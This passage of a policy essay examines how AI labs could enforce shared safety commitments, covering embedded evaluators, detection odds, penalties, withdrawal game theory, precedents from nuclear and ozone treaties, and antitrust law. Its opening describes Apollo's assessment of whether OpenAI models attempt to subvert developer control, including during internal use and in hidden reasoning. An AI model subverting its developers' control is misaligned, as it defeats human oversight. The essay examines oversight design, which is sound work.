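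Apollo's task comes closest to what a worried partner would want to know. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) lists four claims that Apollo is to assess: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control, that tough tests don't provoke them to try, that they haven't tried during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. OpenAI promised Apollo access to selected unreleased models, snapshots from training, relevant training data, records of flagged behaviour, and researchers who can explain them.

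Critics answered within a day that this was not what Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who pointed out that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's scope was narrower than METR had proposed in October.

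OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Both statements may be true, but Altman pledged access like an employee's, and Transluce says its pilot doesn't offer that. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its promises under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. A rival that had counted on a matching pledge got something weaker, and OpenAI never had to announce that it was breaking its promise.

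The disagreement grew sharper in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said this misrepresented the initial access. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports him saying that the evaluators have the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo can ask for more. Neither side named a request that OpenAI had refused, so it is hard to say who is right about the negotiations. Meinke's worry about scope is sound, however, because one training run cannot show what models did during internal use, which is the third of Apollo's four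 claims. Nightingale predicts that Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

A review is less likely to find a breach if the lab chooses which training run the evaluator sees. Suppose a lab has five large runs under way and is breaking the agreement in one of them. If the lab chooses, it will offer one of the other four. If the evaluator instead examines one run at random each month, and always recognises a breach when it sees one, it has a 20 per cent chance of finding the breach in the first month and a 49 per cent chance within three months. OpenAI's choice of its largest run is defensible because a breach there would probably do the most harm, but partners who suspect a different run learn nothing about it.

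Evaluators also need enough time and staff, since a small team with generous access may still produce a shallow review. Mother Jones reports that when METR and another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face attack, their three researchers spent six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents, whose work one of the researchers described as often wrong or overconfident.

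### Whom they may tell

In early October both labs wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to anonymous sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight*. The labs feared findings would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential details, not to approve whole reports.

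The terms they eventually published are better than that. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR can publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. OpenAI has more latitude under its terms with Apollo. It may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that its right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work was essential to the agreement.

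Apollo cannot publish anything based on a conversation with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. A refusal gives partners some information, but they can't safely treat every refusal as a sign of guilt. It would amount to an admission if a lab always attested to harmless facts, but a lab will also refuse in order to protect trade secrets.

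OpenAI's protocols also cover dispute resolution, cooling-off periods and responsible disclosure, but the argument over Apollo's scope still reached social media. A partner following it could tell that the evaluator was unhappy, but not whether OpenAI had broken a promise to the other labs.

Even a frank public report may reach partners too late. Apollo's pilot lasts four months, and neither side has given a date for the final report. In the earlier worked example, lengthening the detection lag from one month to four lowers the ceiling on the monthly chance that somebody ends the race from 47 per cent to about 11 per cent. If an evaluator finds a breach in the second week but isn't allowed to disclose it until the final report, the review hardly shortens the lag.

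Partners could ask evaluators for a short verdict on each shared promise instead of a full report. Within a few days of each inspection, the evaluator would tell every partner whether the lab had kept the promise, broken it, or not shown enough to tell. This would reveal almost nothing that a rival could copy. The third verdict would need as much thought as the others, because a lab with something to hide would restrict access to get it. The partners could sensibly give the lab two weeks to provide the missing access, then treat continued uncertainty as a breach.

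Reuters reports that in October the labs discussed a proposal to stop evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time, which would make it harder to compare labs. Anthropic already keeps METR's embedded team separate from METR colleagues who work with it on other projects. The labs have good reason to want this separation, because it protects trade secrets. But if no evaluator can compare two labs, each may be passing a test that the other would consider too easy. The labs could compromise by letting the separate teams agree on their tests and share their verdicts, but not their evidence.

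Employees are usually the first to know about a breach, and they can tell an evaluator where to look. Doing so has become riskier since OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and broken its trust in other ways, and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns. The researchers, who had all recently voiced alarm in public, believe these reasons were a pretext for firing them over their safety advocacy.

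Outsiders cannot settle that dispute from the public statements. Either way, other employees have seen that talking to an outside safety group can end in dismissal, and many will be more careful. A lab has a legitimate interest in stopping leaks, so partners can't reasonably demand that its staff be free to send documents to anyone. They could instead demand that any employee be allowed to speak privately to the embedded evaluator about a suspected breach of a shared commitment. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR's team as colleagues is a partial step towards this. OpenAI's approved list works against it, because the company may not have thought to approve the employee whom the evaluator most needs to hear from.

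### The Evaluator Forum's conditions

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that more than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations signed on 18 September, lists five conditions a credible programme must meet. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, is among them. Some signatories work for METR and Transluce, which would gain from better access, but many have no such stake. The table compares the conditions with the top tier of Anthropic's programme and with OpenAI's pilot.

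| Condition | Anthropic, with METR | OpenAI's first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with full editorial control and no other significant business with the lab | Largely met: METR takes no money from AI companies, and Anthropic cannot veto its findings | Mixed: Apollo draws its own conclusions, but Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Several organisations with different expertise, free to disagree | Partly met: the others have much narrower access | Largely met: four organisations with different tasks |
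| Openness about methods, findings and access, with redactions limited in purpose and time | Largely met: narrow redactions that METR can challenge | Partly met: Apollo can explain its limits, but needs attestation to use what staff say |
| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Partly met: METR's donors pay for its work, but Anthropic still controls entry | Uncertain: OpenAI may not redact a finding merely for being unfavourable, but it also controls entry |
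| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Nearly met: the main gap is model architecture | Not met: limited scope, approved staff and no Slack |

Anthropic does better on most rows, but only because the comparison uses METR. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, and would probably fail the first condition. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least a billion dollars to developing new safeguards together. Goodfire's position at OpenAI is also ambiguous. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's task looks like contract work. But he also cites a report that Goodfire turned down a takeover by OpenAI worth more than $5 billion, which suggests that it values its independence.

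A lab could meet all five conditions and still give its partners no basis for acting. The signatories want evaluators to be able to reach the lab's board and the public, but they don't ask that evaluators have a right to inform other labs, or that all labs be judged against a common set of promises. Those omissions are reasonable in a letter about public accountability, but partners who want to restrain each other would have to add both provisions.

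### What follows a bad finding

When evaluators publish their findings, others decide whether to act on them. Publication can have some effect; NPR reports that METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research led to calls for new regulation. A group could also require the reviewed lab to answer each recommendation by a deadline, or let the evaluator veto a training run or release. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced that its evaluators can stop anything.

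The less often reviewers catch breaches, the larger the penalty must be to deter them. In the one-off prisoner's dilemma, a lab gains 1 by escalating while its partner holds back. If reviewers catch half of all breaches, the lab must lose at least 2 when caught, or it will still gain on average by escalating. If they catch a fifth, it must lose at least 5, which is more than any payoff in the game. Reviewers with poor access catch fewer breaches, so deterrence requires threatening a penalty so large that partners may not believe it.

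Reviewers make mistakes, so partners would be unwise to let a single finding trigger the strongest consequence, a veto that stops a lab's work for months. Suppose 10 of 100 labs are breaking the agreement, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of the guilty labs but also wrongly accuse 10 per cent of the innocent ones. They would accuse nine guilty labs and nine innocent ones. Partners could let a single finding stop a run for a week while a second evaluator checks it.

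Even bank examiners can be slow to use their legal powers. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that its staff had not made the bank fix its problems quickly enough. Labs that adopted this model would need to set deadlines for fixing problems as well as appoint examiners.

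American nuclear power offers the most encouraging precedent for review by peers. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) refers to the risk these companies shared, that a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. About every two years, INPO sends a team of its own staff and engineers from other companies to inspect and grade each plant. It keeps the grades from the public, but the chief executives learn how every plant has done at an annual meeting. Those whose plants did badly are embarrassed in front of the people whose opinion they care about most. The grades also affect what each company pays the industry's mutual insurer for cover.

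Rees relies mainly on interviews and industry documents. He credits INPO with a large part in the industry's improvement during the 1980s, when emergency shutdowns became much rarer. The federal regulator also tightened its rules in those years, and there was no comparable industry without an INPO, so his evidence cannot separate INPO's effect from the regulator's.

The Peach Bottom case in Pennsylvania shows how much the peers depended on the regulator. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting its owner, Philadelphia Electric, to fix the problems. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then wrote the company a scathing letter in which he blamed its senior management, and its two top executives left during 1988. Peer pressure helped to remove the people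 responsible, which the shutdown alone might not have done, but it worked only after the regulator had closed the plant. Rees concludes that INPO's authority rests partly on the regulator's backing.

The chemical industry tried something closer to the White House Accord. Its American trade association launched Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt codes of good practice, but for years no outsider checked whether they did, and the association did not expel those that fell short.

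King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and industry, and combined the results by firm. Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to join the industry's self-regulation program. After joining, members improved more slowly than firms that stayed out.

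Members chose to join, so other differences between them and non-members could explain part of the gap. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later tried to allow for this by comparing members' plants with similar plants outside the scheme, and found that membership raised toxic air pollution by about 16 per cent. The most likely explanation is that joining improved a firm's reputation whether or not it cleaned up, so heavy polluters had the most to gain from signing and little reason to pollute less afterwards.

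An attack like the one on Hugging Face damages trust in all labs, much as an accident at one reactor damages trust in all reactor owners. But in the 1980s most American electricity companies had regional monopolies, so one could show its methods to another without losing customers. Labs compete for the same customers with similar products, which makes it much harder for them to copy INPO's inspections by engineers from other companies. They could more easily copy its annual meeting, where a common evaluator could show the heads of all the labs how well each had kept the same promises, without revealing how any of them trains its models.

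## Threatening to withdraw, and penalties short of withdrawal

Embarrassment in front of other chief executives may not stop a lab that expects to win an enormous market by escalating. Its partners could make a harsher threat: to leave the shared commitment and race too. The earlier formula for compliance assumed they would carry out this threat, but doing so might leave them worse off.

### When a threat to leave is credible

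Suppose lab B has escalated. If lab A keeps holding back, it gets *S*. If A leaves the agreement, both labs race and it gets *P*. A will therefore carry out its threat to leave only if *P* is greater than *S*. The table gives two cases, both with *T* = 4, *R* = 3 and *S* = 0.

| | *P* = 1 | *P* = −10 |
|---|---|---|
| A stays and holds back alone | A gets 0, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A leaves and both race | Each gets 1 | Each gets −10 |
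| A's better response | Leave | Stay |
| What B can expect from escalating, against 3 for complying | 1 | 4 |

When *P* is 1, B expects to end up with 1 instead of 3, so the threat restrains it. When *P* is −10, the threatened race would hurt B far more, but B expects A to back down, so the threat does not restrain it.

Game theorists call the second case chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. B has a reason to hide a breach for as long as it can in a prisoner's dilemma, but in chicken it may do better to announce the breach and make it hard to reverse, because A will then give way.

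Partners who believe an open race is more dangerous are therefore less able to restrain one another by threatening to resume it. Lowering *P* from 1 to −1 seemed earlier to make compliance easier, but only under the assumption that partners would race however much it harmed them. With *S* at 0 and *P* at −1, they would rather stay in the agreement than race.

The danger that A would *add* by joining the race weakens its threat to withdraw. Suppose every lab loses 100 points in a catastrophe and that, apart from this risk, A gets 1 point by racing alongside B and 0 by holding back. If B is harmless on its own but two racing labs have an 11 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, *P* is 1 − 11, or −10, and *S* is 0, so A does better by holding back. But if B alone already creates a 10 per cent risk, and A would raise it only to 10.5 per cent, *S* is −10 and *P* is −9.5, so A would leave.

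A lab can make its threat to withdraw more believable by claiming that its own racing would add little danger. Anthropic made a similar argument when it dropped its unconditional promise to pause, saying that less careful developers would set the pace if it stopped alone. But a lab that believes this has a reason to race whenever a rival looks careless, so its promise to hold back also becomes less reliable.

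The threat also favours whichever partner worries least. Suppose A puts *P* at −10, while B thinks the danger is exaggerated and puts it at 1. Only B can credibly threaten to leave, and it can use that advantage to demand easier terms.

### Responses that stop short of a full race

A partner could retaliate by speeding up only a little. Let *r* be how far it goes towards a full race, from 0 to 1. Suppose it wins back *r* points of lost business, and the added danger lowers each lab's payoff by 11*r*² points, so that a full race still leaves the partner with −10. The partner then gains from retaliating only if *r* is below 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If the escalating lab also loses 3*r* points of business, a 9 per cent response leaves it with about 3.6, more than the 3 it gets by complying. On these numbers, no believable retaliation is strong enough to deter escalation. Partners would do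 better to compete in ways that add no danger, for instance by each independently cutting the price of models it has already tested.

The labs could also agree in advance that all their restrictions lapse automatically once an evaluator finds a breach, so that B cannot count on A backing down. But evaluators make mistakes. If false findings set off a full race one time in ten, the average value of complying falls from 3 to 1.7. If they do so more than about 23 per cent of the time, it falls below the 0 that a lab gets by holding back alone. And even when a restriction lapses, A's managers still have to decide whether to start the dangerous training run, so they can still back down.

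Delegation suits penalties that a third party can carry out alone. Each lab could leave money with an escrow agent, who would give it to independent safety research if the evaluator confirmed a breach. Suppose an early release would earn a lab $500 million and the evaluator catches half of such breaches. With a deposit of more than $1 billion, the lab would lose money on average by releasing early, even if it kept the profit. The deposit shouldn't go to the partners, because they would then have a reason to accuse each other. Unlike the threat to race, this penalty costs the partners nothing to carry out and makes no model more dangerous, though no group of labs has announced a deposit like this. States have used money in a similar way, as when the United States put financial pressure on Britain over Suez in 1956 without threatening to leave NATO.

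### A graduated procedure

A group could begin with the mildest response and move to a stronger one only if the lab fails to correct the problem. The time limits below are illustrative.

| Step | What happens | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Private query | Partners ask the lab to explain within 7 days and to freeze the disputed work | The lab stalls, or uses the warning to hide evidence |
| Reviewed finding | An evaluator accepted by all investigates and reports to the partners within 21 days | The lab refuses access, or the evaluator gets it wrong |
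| Published finding | The evaluator publishes its verdict and the lab's reply | Customers and investors don't care, or can't tell who is right |
| Suspended benefits | The lab loses specified benefits until it complies | The benefits are worth less than the escalation, or losing them removes the lab's reason to stay |
| Exit | A partner gives notice that it will leave, with reasons | Nobody believes it, or the offender is glad to be free as well |

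The early steps protect innocent labs but delay punishment, and the formula for compliance includes every month between a breach and its punishment. If partners need one month to detect a breach and two more to complete the procedure, the ceiling on the monthly chance that someone ends the race falls from 47 to 16 per cent in the earlier example. The freeze in the first step limits the harm from this delay, because a lab gains much less from stalling if the disputed training run has stopped. Partners could agree to move straight to a published finding if a lab refuses to freeze its work.

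### Notice periods and the nuclear treaties

Later negotiators have studied Article X of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which countries began signing in 1968, more closely than any other exit clause. The text, given in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, allows a country to withdraw if it "decides that extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The country must give three months' notice to every other party and to the UN Security Council, and state what the events were.

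The negotiators adapted this clause from the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, adding the requirements to give reasons and to notify the Security Council. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), who both helped negotiate the NPT, explain in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* that the negotiators included the Council because it can act on threats to peace. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) write in *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History* that having to state reasons discourages arbitrary exits and helps other countries respond quickly, since they know which claims to answer. The Council may judge the reasons but cannot veto the withdrawal.

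The three-month notice period gives the other parties time to offer a deal or prepare for the departure. It also keeps the departing country under its obligations, so it can't lawfully build a bomb the day after it announces its withdrawal. A notice period would do the same for labs if the limits and the embedded evaluators stayed in place until it ended.

North Korea went through almost every step of the graduated procedure. In 1992 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found that its declared plutonium didn't match their own analysis, and asked to see two more sites. IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* gives the sequence that followed:

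- **February to May 1993:** The agency demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused, and on 12 March gave notice that it would leave the NPT. The agency's board found it in breach on 1 April, and the Security Council called on it to comply on 11 May.
- **June 1993:** North Korea suspended its withdrawal.
- **June 1994:** On 10 June the board suspended all technical assistance except medical aid. Three days later North Korea left the agency, though it was still a party to the treaty.
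- **October 1994:** Under a deal with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium facilities in return for two power reactors, which a US-led consortium was to build.

The notice period gave diplomats time to talk in 1993, but it also gave the accused country leverage. RFE/RL describes a pattern of brinkmanship in which North Korea announced its withdrawal and then won American concessions on energy. A lab caught in a breach could try the same, and partners who feared its departure might reward it for staying.

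The deal broke down in October 2002, when American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium programme, which it denied. In November the consortium announced that it would stop sending North Korea fuel oil, which it had supplied at up to 500,000 tonnes a year (Kerr, *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*). In December North Korea said it would restart its reactor. It also cut the inspectors' seals and expelled the inspectors.

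On 10 January 2003, North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT immediately. It claimed that 89 days of its 1993 withdrawal notice still counted, so it needed to give only one more day's notice. Bunn and Timerbaev doubt that a country can revive an old notice, and they think North Korea's reasons for leaving would have been inadequate even if it had given the full 90 days' notice. The Security Council did nothing to stop the withdrawal, partly because China would probably have vetoed an order to do so. The Council expressed "concern" in April 2003 and imposed sanctions in October 2006, after North Korea reported a nuclear test.

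North Korea escalated after its benefits were suspended in both 1994 and 2002, but this doesn't prove that the suspensions caused the escalation. It already had plutonium that it had not accounted for, and may have planned to leave anyway. Still, a benefit can restrain a member only while the member has it or expects to get it back. Partners could therefore withhold benefits in parts and say exactly what the lab must do to recover each part.

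North Korea's exit also exposed two gaps in the wording that labs could close in their own contract. First, the contract could void any withdrawal notice that a lab cancels, so that the lab would have to give notice again if it later decided to leave. Second, the contract could make some duties outlast membership. North Korea's inspection agreement lasted only as long as its membership of the treaty, and in its withdrawal statement North Korea declared itself free of that agreement too (reproduced in The World and Japan Database, 2003). A contract between labs could require a departing lab to let the evaluator finish examining every model it had trained while it was a member.

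Nielsen and Simpson find that the drafters mostly imagined a country leaving because someone else had broken the treaty or threatened it from outside, and gave little thought to a country leaving without such a reason. An early British and American draft of the 1963 clause named the permitted grounds, including a breach by another party, but the Soviet Union wanted looser wording. For labs, the release clauses described above are the closest equivalent to that early draft.

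The United States used a similar clause to withdraw from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. The clause required six months' notice and a statement of the "extraordinary events" behind the decision, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*. The United States gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that the US government had first tried to get Russia's approval for tests that the treaty prohibited, and chose to leave when that failed.

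In *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, Putin (2001) called the decision a mistake but said that it was no surprise and did not threaten Russia's security, because Russia could already penetrate missile defences. The withdrawal clause let the United States leave without a crisis, but the prospect of its leaving had not persuaded Russia to change the terms. Russia retaliated only slightly. The day after the exit took effect, it declared itself no longer bound by START II, a treaty on multiple-warhead missiles, which had never come into force. A lab that threatens to leave unless its partners relax the rules may also fail to persuade them if they can manage without it.

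### What a group of labs could take away

Some of the benefits that partners might suspend already exist. Member firms of the Frontier Model Forum signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three subjects it covers: flaws in models, threats from people trying to break into or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, says that members have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks and better safety protocols. Labs also do joint research. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the three labs had been working together for several weeks by mid-September.

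| Benefit | Status in December 2026 | Drawback as a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Shared threat information | Exists among the Forum's members | Losing it could make the lab's models less safe |
| Joint safety research | Exists | May slow safety work at every lab |
| A say in common standards | The White House Accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly | The lab may ignore standards it didn't help to write |
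| A compliance certificate for customers | Only an idea | Works only if customers care |
| Cheaper insurance | Only an idea for labs, though nuclear operators have it | A rich lab can pay more or insure itself |
| Access to cloud computing | Labs buy it now, but no known pact makes it depend on compliance | A lab with its own data centres can ignore it |

Partners should be most reluctant to withhold the benefits that exist now, such as warnings about new jailbreaks. A lab that doesn't hear about a jailbreak may leave its model vulnerable, and the public would bear the harm. The IAEA faced a similar problem in 1994 and exempted medical aid from suspension. Labs could keep sending a suspended partner urgent warnings while excluding it from joint projects and meetings.

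It would also be awkward for the Forum to punish a member. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* criteria call for applicants to show that their safety reviews can delay or stop a release, but include no procedure for suspending a member that later ignores its own reviews. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* notes that the sharing agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how, or whether, the Forum enforces it. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, members' representatives oversee the organisation and members' fees pay for it. Expelling a member would therefore cost the Forum income and require the support of people whose own employers might later face expulsion.

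The threat of expulsion also doesn't apply to every lab. Musk's company, which signed the White House Accord, was not among the six members that Meserole (2026), the Forum's director, listed for a congressional subcommittee in June. The Forum also plans to test sharing with labs that aren't members. That is good for safety, but it makes membership less valuable and expulsion a weaker penalty. According to International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026), labs have discussed founding another joint safety body. They could give it the power to suspend members from the start.

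Cloud suppliers could apply much stronger pressure, because a lab that loses its computing power can't train models. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell computing power and also develop models, so a rival lab might suspect them of using a safety rule to get rid of a competitor. If several suppliers agreed to refuse a lab's business, they would also face antitrust risk, which Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* already identifies in agreements to slow down.

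Making a benefit expire by default may be easier than taking it away. The NPT forbids suppliers to send nuclear material to a country without nuclear weapons unless IAEA safeguards cover the material, so a supplier must refuse even if nobody has voted to punish the country. Similarly, insurers or customers could require a new certificate from a lab's evaluator every three months. A lab that blocked the evaluator would then lose the benefit without its partners having to accuse it of anything.

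The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the most encouraging precedent for a penalty that doesn't worsen the original danger. It needed ratification by at least 11 parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's estimated consumption in 1986, so small users couldn't bring it into force alone. It took effect on 1 January 1989. Labs could similarly weight signatures by computing power, though a two-thirds rule would let any lab with more than a third of the total block the agreement.

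Members then had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year. A 1990 amendment also required them to stop exporting the chemicals to non-members from 1993. A country outside the treaty lost both customers and suppliers, unless members agreed it was already keeping to the limits. Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), gives these restrictions much of the credit for the treaty's success. The threat to apply them was credible because members lost little by doing so, and banning trade did not release more of the chemicals into the air. Every member of the United Nations had joined by 2009. Industry also helped by developing substitutes, and rich countries by paying poorer ones to switch.

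Members that break the Montreal Protocol can receive assistance, then a caution, then a suspension of their rights. When Russia said in 1995 that it could not stop producing ozone-depleting chemicals on time, the other members limited where it could export them, and foreign donors helped pay to close its factories. Production ended in 2000, several years late. Partner labs could also offer help, for example by lending engineers to a lab that missed a deadline for installing monitors.

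The AI equivalent of those trade restrictions would be to deny outsiders something they need and can't easily get elsewhere. Labs don't control access to customers, and each lab could get computing power from several sources. Without cooperation from chipmakers, cloud companies or governments, a group of labs would have far less leverage than the Protocol's members had.

### Who leaves first

Even a credible withdrawal may remove the member that a group most needs. The economist Albert Hirschman analysed this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People dissatisfied with an organisation can leave (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). Those who care most about quality are often the best at complaining, but they may also be the first to leave. In one of his examples, parents move their children from a declining state school to a private one, and the state school loses the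 parents who would have fought hardest to improve it.

Suppose five labs want safety standards of 9, 7, 6, 4 and 2 on a ten-point scale, and they adopt the median, 6. Each lab will leave if the standard is at least two points lower than it wants, so the lab that wants 9 leaves. The median of the other four is 5, so the lab that wants 7 leaves too. The median then falls to 4, the lab that wants 6 leaves, and the last two labs settle on 3. If the most cautious lab had accepted 6, all five would have kept that standard.

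But the most cautious lab also fears an open race the most, so it would be the last to leave if leaving meant racing. If it kept its own safeguards and only stopped endorsing rules it no longer trusted, it could be the first to leave. This threat is more credible because carrying it out would add no danger, and the lab would lose only its influence over the others. It would restrain a partner that relies on the group's reputation to reassure customers or regulators, but not one that would be glad to see a critic leave.

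Hirschman saw that danger can keep people inside an organisation as well as drive them out. If the organisation does serious public harm, members would still suffer that harm after leaving, and they may stay because they expect it to behave even worse without them. They feel more necessary as its behaviour worsens. A cautious lab or a worried employee could come to tolerate one breach after another by reasoning this way.

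When Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, he warned that the leading labs were "gaming with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. ABC News notes that Amodei, Altman and Musk called for a slowdown after his resignation. He may have added to the pressure on them, but Amodei had signed the employees' statement on pacing in July, and the Hugging Face attack had given all three a reason to speak. Hirschman recognised that someone who leaves can keep fighting from outside. But Coxon gave up the chance to learn of the next decision in time and object to it in private.

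Employees who stay can lose that chance too. Tomek Korbak wrote on 11 September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy to be allowed to say so. About three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed him and two other safety researchers. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni, who was also dismissed, was doing "cross-company work" on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, according to the researchers' letter quoted in AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

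Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other labs and evaluators lost two of the people at OpenAI best placed to tell them whether the company was keeping its promises. According to the letter, current staff have become afraid to speak. The letter also expressed fear that OpenAI would use the case to end its work with METR, but instead METR joined the company's assessment programme in November. Partners could make such departures less damaging by requiring each lab to let its embedded evaluator interview everyone who leaves a safety team, including anyone dismissed.

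## What competition law allows, and what needs a government

Labs that use some of the checks described so far could be sued under competition law (antitrust law in the US), which restricts agreements between rivals. Critics already compare a pacing pact to a cartel. Amodei wrote in September that some useful coordination would need government support. In a footnote quoted by Holland & Knight, he added that this could mean "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". How much government help a group of labs needs depends on what its members want to agree on.

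### American law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade", which courts take to mean unreasonable restraints. It applies only to agreements, so a lab can delay its own model without violating it, even if its rivals independently do the same. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal *per se*, which means they won't hear a justification. They judge most others by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. Companies that lose a private case pay three times the damage they caused, and managers who fix prices can go to prison.

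Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a restriction of output, and that a safety motive would then probably not make it lawful. Labs would face less legal risk if they funded safety research jointly and each set its own timetable.

Even under the rule of reason, safety is a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful. Labs that defend a slowdown by saying that racing is dangerous would be making nearly the same claim. They could argue instead that a common standard gives customers a better product because customers can't judge a model's safety, but that argument supports shared tests better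 than a shared delay.

A conditional commitment can create legal risk even before anyone accepts it. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons. Its chief executive had told investors that Valassis would raise prices if its only rival stopped pursuing Valassis's customers. The FTC called this an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled. "We will stop training if these three rivals do" has the same form, though it concerns safety rather than prices, and no American authority is known to have objected to such a pledge.

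Collective punishment could count as a group boycott, in which competitors jointly cut a company off from something it needs. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had made its members disconnect their private telephone lines to two Texas dealers, without telling the dealers why or giving them a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the exchange's legal power to police its members did not excuse this. In a 1985 case about a buying cooperative, the Court said that expelling a member isn't automatically illegal unless the group has market power or controls something the member needs to compete. Excluding a lab from research meetings would therefore probably not be automatically illegal, but jointly refusing to sell it computing power might be.

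Courts are more lenient with private standards, as long as the procedure is fair. Makers of steel conduit lost in the Supreme Court in 1988 after they packed a fire-safety association's meeting to vote down a competing plastic product. A 2004 law guarantees that standards bodies are judged under the rule of reason and, if they notify the government, limits their liability to actual damages. These protections don't extend to the companies that take part, so labs would still be exposed to ordinary antitrust liability.

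### European law

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty on economic matters prohibits agreements that restrict competition. It also makes them void, so a partner could not ask a court to enforce one, and the European Commission can fine each company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. An agreement escapes the ban if it

- improves production or technical progress,
- gives consumers a fair share of the benefit,
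- restricts competition no more than necessary, and
- leaves substantial competition in place.

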